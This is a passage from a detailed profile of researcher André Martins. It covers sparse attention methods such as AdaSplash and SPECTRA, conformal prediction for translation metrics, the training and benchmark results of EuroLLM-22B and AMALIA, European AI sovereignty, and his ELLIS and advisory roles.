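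In principle, zeros should also save time, since a program can skip any word with no weight. For years they instead made attention slower, because the program had to calculate every score before it knew which weights were zero, and had to make further passes through the data to find the threshold. *AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) addressed both problems. Its first author, Nuno Gonçalves, was an incoming student in the joint doctoral program between Carnegie Mellon and IST, which Martins had also attended.

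The older general method finds the threshold by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range where it could lie. For the three scores above, with α = 2, the range runs from 0 to 0.667. The midpoint, 0.333, gives weights that add up to 1.133, so the threshold must be higher. The next midpoint, 0.5, gives a total of 0.8, so the threshold must be lower. Repeated halving slowly approaches the answer, 0.4. AdaSplash instead uses Halley's method, which estimates the threshold from how fast the total changes and how that rate itself changes. In this example it would jump directly from 0.333 to 0.4. If a jump lands outside the known range, the program falls back on bisection.

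Gonçalves and colleagues timed the new method at 2.38 milliseconds and the old one at 36.67 on random scores for sequences of 8,192 tokens. With α = 1.5, the new method reached machine precision in three rounds instead of 23.

AdaSplash saves computation by dividing the table of attention weights into blocks and skipping those that contain only zeros. Its main practical benchmark is FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of softmax attention whose running time does not depend on sparsity. AdaSplash was slower than FlashAttention-2 when attention was dense, but became faster as sparsity grew. This advantage comes from the training step that adjusts the network. When the network is only producing an output, AdaSplash is always slower, because finding the threshold requires extra reads from memory. The team also trained models for text classification, document retrieval and language modelling,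 and reported strong performance.

*AdaSplash-2*, a faster version, followed in April 2026. It reports more than twice the speed of FlashAttention-2 at the highest sparsity. The researchers set the sparsity artificially in that test, and a real model gains little unless its zeros fill whole blocks. They did not test FlashAttention-3, a newer rival, arguing that AdaSplash-2 could adopt the same hardware optimisations with more engineering.

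### Do zeros explain a model?

In 2016, before speed became an argument for sparse attention, Martins and Astudillo suggested that zeros would make a model more interpretable by showing which inputs were "potentially relevant for a decision". In the parcel sentence, a reader would have only two words to consider.

But a zero means only that one head took nothing directly from that word. Another head may have used it, and by a transformer's second layer the numbers for *parcel* may already include information from *reached*. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace raised a related objection in 2019. For many text classifiers, they found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction, which makes it hard to treat any one set of weights as the reason for an answer.

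In *The Explanation Game* (2020), Treviso and Martins proposed a way to test explanations of a text classifier's decisions. An explainer passes a few words from the text to a "layperson", either a human or another program, that tries to guess the classifier's answer. The more often the layperson guesses correctly, the better the explanation. Explainers based on attention did better than those based on gradients or on deleting words to see how the classifier's output changed.

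The game shows that the chosen words carry information about the classifier's answer, but not that the classifier relied on them. For example, anyone given the word "awful" from a film review can guess that the classifier called the review negative, even if the classifier relied on something else.

*SPECTRA*, by Nuno Guerreiro and Martins (2021), goes further by changing the model. One part selects a limited number of words, and the part that makes the prediction receives only those. A discarded word cannot affect the prediction directly, though it can still influence which other words are selected. SPECTRA generally predicted better than earlier systems of this kind, and its selections were closer to those that people made. Agreement with people makes an explanation plausible, but a model can reach its answer in a way no person would. SPECTRA's zeros are more convincing evidence that a word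 went unused than those in ordinary attention, because its design blocks most of the other ways a discarded word could affect the answer.

### Conformal prediction

Explanations don't tell a user how far to trust a score. If a quality estimation system gives a translation 0.80, the rating a human would give might be 0.78 or 0.50. Conformal prediction turns the single score into an interval that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Chrysoula Zerva and Martins applied it to translation metrics in 2024. With made-up numbers, the simplest version works like this:

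1. The developer collects 99 translations that people have already rated and that the metric did not learn from.
2. For each one, the program calculates the gap between the metric's score and the human rating.
3. It sorts the gaps and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.08.
4. For a new translation with a score of 0.80, it reports an interval from 0.72 to 0.88.

The interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the human rating if the new translation comes from the same source as the other 99. Its gap is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even for a bad metric, though the intervals will be wide.

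The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the 99 translations are news articles and the new one is a customer's chat message. It also fails when a model writes text, because each word depends on the words before it. Martins and his colleagues published two methods in 2024 for data of this kind. The guarantee also holds only on average. If there are equal numbers of German and Estonian translations, intervals that succeed for 95% of the German ones and 85% of the Estonian ones still reach 90% overall, so the overall figure overstates how reliable they are for Estonian.

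Margarida Campos, João Calém, Martins and others connected this method to sparsemax in *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025). For classification, conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of an interval. They proved that the labels to which sparsemax gives a nonzero probability can form such a set, with the usual guarantee, if the developer first divides the scores by a suitable number, called the temperature.

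The three scores from the parcel example show how, if we treat them as the scores of three labels. Each label's total is the sum of the differences between its score and every higher score. The total is 0 for the first label, 0.2 for the second and 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 for the third. Sparsemax keeps the labels whose total is below the temperature, so it keeps two at a temperature of 1 and all three at 2. The developer calculates the same total for the correct label in each calibration example and uses the results to choose the temperature, just as the gaps determined the interval. The zeros now have a precise meaning that they lack as explanations, because the proof lets a developer choose how often the correct label should be among those that remain. This guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

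### The 2023 diagnosis of language models

Uncertainty was central to the case for DECOLLAGE. According to the project description on CORDIS, models such as BERT and GPT-3 did well on benchmarks but "often fail badly in the wild". They handled unfamiliar kinds of text poorly, did not use context, had memories that no one could trace, and were "poorly calibrated". A model is poorly calibrated when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, for example when only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. When CMU Portugal announced the grant, it described such models as "often unreliable and even misleading". Martins was quoted more mildly, calling the project "a step further in overcoming the limitations of current NLP technologies".

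Applicants for large grants have a reason to make the problem sound serious. In his 2025 talk to doctoral students, Martins said of proposals, "We want to solve big problems; it's not about overselling ideas."

Parts of the diagnosis soon became outdated. BERT could process 512 tokens at once, but by 2024 researchers were studying attention across 128,000 tokens in a small Llama model. Peters and Martins reported in 2025 that recent translation models handled spelling mistakes and other noise far better than earlier ones, although the open models they tested had not been specifically trained to do so.

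The project's wording has also changed. On his website's project page, *DECOLLAGE*, Martins now writes that users commonly find language models capable of reasoning and planning, but that the models remain "very limited in fundamental ways". The list of faults no longer includes calibration. He now writes that "some of these limitations partly stem" from the models' single-block design, which the 2023 text gave as the cause without qualification.

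Most of the project's published work on uncertainty adds an external check to a model without changing the model's own confidence. In a 2025 translation system by António Farinhas, Martins and others, a small model translates first, and a larger one takes over only if the estimated quality of the first translation is low.

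## European language models, ELLIS and public roles

Tower adapted models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had already trained. Martins and partners in several countries also trained EuroLLM, a family of open language models, from scratch. It covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. Versions with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters came out in 2024, and EuroLLM-22B, the largest, followed in December 2025.

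### Why train from scratch

Language models learn mostly from web text, and most EU languages make up very little of it. In Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages, Latvian accounts for 0.09% of the data, Irish for 0.07% and Maltese for 0.03%, according to the European Commission. The least represented half of the EU's official languages together make up 2.4%.

A developer who adapts an existing model inherits these gaps. For example, the largest version of Tower+ was built on a Qwen model, which limited its performance in smaller languages. The developer also inherits the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word fragments it splits text into. A vocabulary drawn mainly from English splits Maltese words into many small pieces, which makes them slower to process. The EuroLLM team started from scratch, so it could choose both the training text and the vocabulary, which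 has 128,000 entries.

The team also wanted a more open model. *EuroLLM-22B*, the February 2026 technical report, argues that most leading models are either closed or come with little information about their training data. Fully open models, whose developers also publish data and code, often focus on English or a few large languages.

UTTER's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B* lists ten partners: IST, Instituto de Telecomunicações, the universities of Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Paris-Saclay, Sorbonne Université, Unbabel, Naver Labs, Aveni and the Artefact Research Center. UTTER, a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, helped fund the work, as did Martins's ERC grant DECOLLAGE and Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, provided time on 400 Nvidia H100 processors in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 supercomputer.

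Martins's role was mainly to lead and supervise. Técnico, as IST is commonly known, credited Unbabel, whose AI research he ran at the time, with leading the 9-billion-parameter model. It calls him the project coordinator for the 22B model. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* names Miguel Moura Ramos and Duarte Alves as key members of the Lisbon team he supervised. In the earlier report, *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025), the first author is Pedro Henrique Martins, and André Martins is listed last.

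### How the team trained EuroLLM-22B

The team trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases, changing the text quality and the learning rate between phases. The learning rate sets how much each batch alters the model.

1. For the first 3.6 trillion tokens, the learning rate rose to its peak and stayed there. The text included web pages, sentences paired with their translations, Wikipedia, scientific papers, books, code and mathematics.
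2. Over the next 400 billion tokens, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The team reduced the share of web text, chose better pages and added whole documents with their translations.
3. Over the last 100 billion tokens, the rate fell to zero. The team used its best data and added 60 billion tokens of books and code, so that the model could handle 32,768 tokens at once instead of 4,096.

To filter Latvian web pages, for example, the team removed duplicates, pages shorter than 200 characters and pages containing the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". A program called EuroFilter then scored each remaining page from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the best pages went into the later phases. EuroFilter learned from translated examples that an English-language filter had rated, so its standard for Latvian pages comes from English ones.

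After this, the model could continue a text but not reliably follow instructions, so the team fine-tuned it on about 10.6 million example requests and answers. English made up 60% of these, other languages 20%, and code, mathematics and science the remaining 20%. The team removed written-out reasoning from the examples, so EuroLLM-22B answers without the long intermediate steps that reasoning models produce.

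### Results

The table compares EuroLLM-22B with other models available in 2025. Scores are averages over the official EU languages that each test covers, except in the last column, which is for English. Apertus and OLMo are fully open. For the other four, the trained parameters are public, but not all the data and code are.

| Model | General knowledge (MMMLU) | School mathematics (MGSM) | Translation (WMT24++) | Translation (WMT25) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
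|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 65.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 67.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 61.7 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 61.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 68.2 | 88.8 | 74.3 | 57.2 | 84.2 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 76.0 | 90.8 | 79.7 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8 | 89.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 79.9 | 92.0 | 81.8 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.9 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.8 |

EuroLLM-22B did better than Apertus-70B, a European model three times its size, in four of the five columns. It translated better than Mistral, Qwen and Llama. But Google's Gemma 3 matched it on one translation test, beat it on the other, and was at least 10 points ahead on everything else. The EuroLLM website's statement that the model "outperforms similar-sized models" is therefore wrong as a general claim. The technical report, however, states that the best open-weights models remain ahead overall.

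The translation scores come from COMET-22. The team had filtered its training data with the related CometKiwi, and this may inflate EuroLLM's scores slightly. On the other tests, three language models judged whether each answer was right.

The report also compares the final model with an earlier preview. New fine-tuning data raised the score for writing code from 43.1 to 53.9 and left translation unchanged. The English score on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, fell from 74.3 to 69.7, although the report calls the improvements "consistent".

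Gemma's results weaken one of the original reasons for the project. By late 2025, an American company's open-weights model could translate the official EU languages about as well on average as a model built for them, though a good average doesn't rule out failures in individual languages. The case for EuroLLM now depends more on who controls the model and what others can do with it.

### Sovereignty and open release

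In the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the EuroLLM-22B launch, Martins called the model a step towards "strengthening Europe's sovereignty in AI" and hoped it would become "a flywheel for innovation so that anyone can develop on top of it". According to the announcement, relying on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta brings "limited openness and uncertain availability".

The Apache 2.0 licence supports this argument. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the model, so no supplier can withdraw it from a hospital or ministry that has a copy. The team also released its web data, fine-tuning examples and code.

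EuroLLM is less independent in how it was made. It was trained on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona that uses Nvidia processors. Alibaba's Qwen models helped generate about 1.7 million mathematical examples for the last training phase, and many of the fine-tuning answers came from Chinese and American models such as DeepSeek and Llama. If their developers stopped releasing models, Europe could keep using EuroLLM, but it would be harder to improve the next version in the same way.

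EuroLLM-22B is also small. Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* associates some of the most advanced systems with more than 400 billion parameters, at least 17 times as many. At the launch, Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh, another leader of the project, defended the smaller size by saying that universities and small organisations can run the model themselves.

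The evidence that others are building on EuroLLM is mixed. In September 2026, the model card for the base 22B version showed 2,517 downloads in the previous month. That is modest for a flagship model, though the count excludes the instruction-tuned version and copies distributed elsewhere. A better measure is whether other developers have built their own models on EuroLLM.

### AMALIA

Martins and João Magalhães of Universidade Nova de Lisboa coordinate AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded language model, according to The Portugal News (2026). Portugal launched the final version, which handles more than text, on 1 July 2026. The project received €5.5 million from the national recovery plan and involved five universities, according to Nova's science faculty, NOVA FCT (2026). Its intended uses include public services, healthcare, defence and education.

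AMALIA addresses a narrower version of EuroLLM's problem. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so a model asked for European Portuguese may write *trem* for "train" where a reader in Lisbon expects *comboio*. Simplício and colleagues took EuroLLM-9B and changed the last phase of its training, adding 5.8 billion tokens from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, after removing pages that had Brazilian web addresses or were low quality. The archive text made up only about 5% of that phase, and most of the rest was long documents, code and EuroLLM's original mix. They then fine-tuned the model on instructions and on pairs of better and worse answers.

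The table compares the 9-billion-parameter text model with EuroLLM-9B and two others. The first column measures how consistently a model writes European Portuguese when asked to. The exams are Portugal's national secondary school exams.

| Model | European Portuguese | Exams, multiple choice | Portuguese exam, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 70.5 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| AMALIA-9B | 95.9 | 68.4 | 66.0 |
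| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 82.8 | 77.3 |

AMALIA writes European Portuguese, rather than another variety, more reliably than any other model tested, but Gemma and Qwen do much better on the exams. AMALIA's developers had judged the larger Gemma 3 27B to be the best open model for European Portuguese and used it to write some of their training examples. Google's Gemini assigned the scores in the first and last columns, although Simplício and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with human ones.

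The saved computing time matters more to Martins's argument than the ranking does. The additional pretraining took 80 hours on 256 processors, or about 20,500 processor-hours. That is roughly 1% of the 2 million hours EuroHPC has granted the EuroLLM team on Jupiter, a newer supercomputer, to add speech, images and video. A national project could therefore specialise a model it could not easily have trained from scratch. But AMALIA is weak evidence of wider uptake, because Martins, Ramos and Alves worked on both models.

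### Why the Commission chose Mixtral

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission's translation department released the EU Institutional LLM, which builds on Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral AI (Slator, 2026). It uses Mixtral rather than EuroLLM, although the department seems an obvious user of EuroLLM because it works in all 24 official EU languages. The department continued Mixtral's training on Euramis, the EU institutions' database of professionally translated texts. The model already powers eSummary, the Commission's document summarisation service.

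The department says it chose an existing European open model because it wanted European technology at the core of the project. Timing probably mattered too. EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* shows that the project had computing time from July 2024 and had already named Mixtral 8x7B as its base. EuroLLM-9B did not appear until that December, so the department did not reject either of the larger EuroLLM models.

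EuroLLM is one of several routes to the independence Martins wants. OpenEuroLLM, a separate consortium despite its name, also trained a model from scratch. According to its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, more than twice EuroLLM's total. In June 2026, the European Commission announced a third effort, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a much larger open model for the same 24 languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*).

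### ELLIS and other public roles

Martins is also a Fellow of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which connects machine learning researchers through fellowships, research programmes and local units. ELLIS lists him as one of the directors of its natural language processing programme. He held both positions by March 2025, when the Lisbon Academy of Sciences last edited his profile.

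Mário Figueiredo, one of Martins's doctoral advisers, directs ELLIS Unit Lisbon, the network's local branch, founded in 2020. The unit held the ELLIS doctoral symposium on trustworthy AI at IST from 27 to 30 July 2026, with more than 100 participants, according to INESC-ID (2026), one of the unit's member institutes. The programme published by ELLIS listed Martins on the opening afternoon, on multilingual translation. It also listed two former members of his group, Marcos Treviso and Zita Marinho, as members of the unit's faculty.

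In February 2024 EuroHPC appointed Martins to its Research and Innovation Advisory Group for two years. Portugal's Foundation for Science and Technology had nominated him, according to its *Portuguese researcher selected as expert for European advisory group on supercomputing*. The group's 12 members draft EuroHPC's research agenda and advise on training and international cooperation.

Martins's own project depended on EuroHPC's supercomputers. The group's duties, as listed by EuroHPC JU, do not include awarding computing time to individual projects, though its agenda helps shape later calls for proposals. The term has ended, and EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that new members were appointed on 24 April 2026. It is unclear whether Martins is among them.

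He is also a board member of the European Association for Machine Translation, which brings together researchers, developers and users. He co-founded the Lisbon Machine Learning School and still helps to organise it. INESC-ID listed the school's 2026 edition for 20 July, a week before the ELLIS symposium.

### Honours since 2023

The Lisbon Academy of Sciences elected Martins a corresponding member on 25 May 2023, in its section for information sciences and technologies. In its profile of him, the academy highlights his work on machine translation, quality estimation, and structure and interpretability in neural networks.

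Martins won a 2026 award from the University of Lisbon and the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos for computer science and informatics engineering, according to the university's *Prémios Científicos Universidade de Lisboa/Caixa Geral de Depósitos 2026* (2026). A jury decides the awards, which cover 26 fields. According to Ciências ULisboa, the university's science faculty, they reward the entrants with the highest indicators of scientific productivity. The prize therefore recognises the volume and reach of his recent research within the university rather than any single result.
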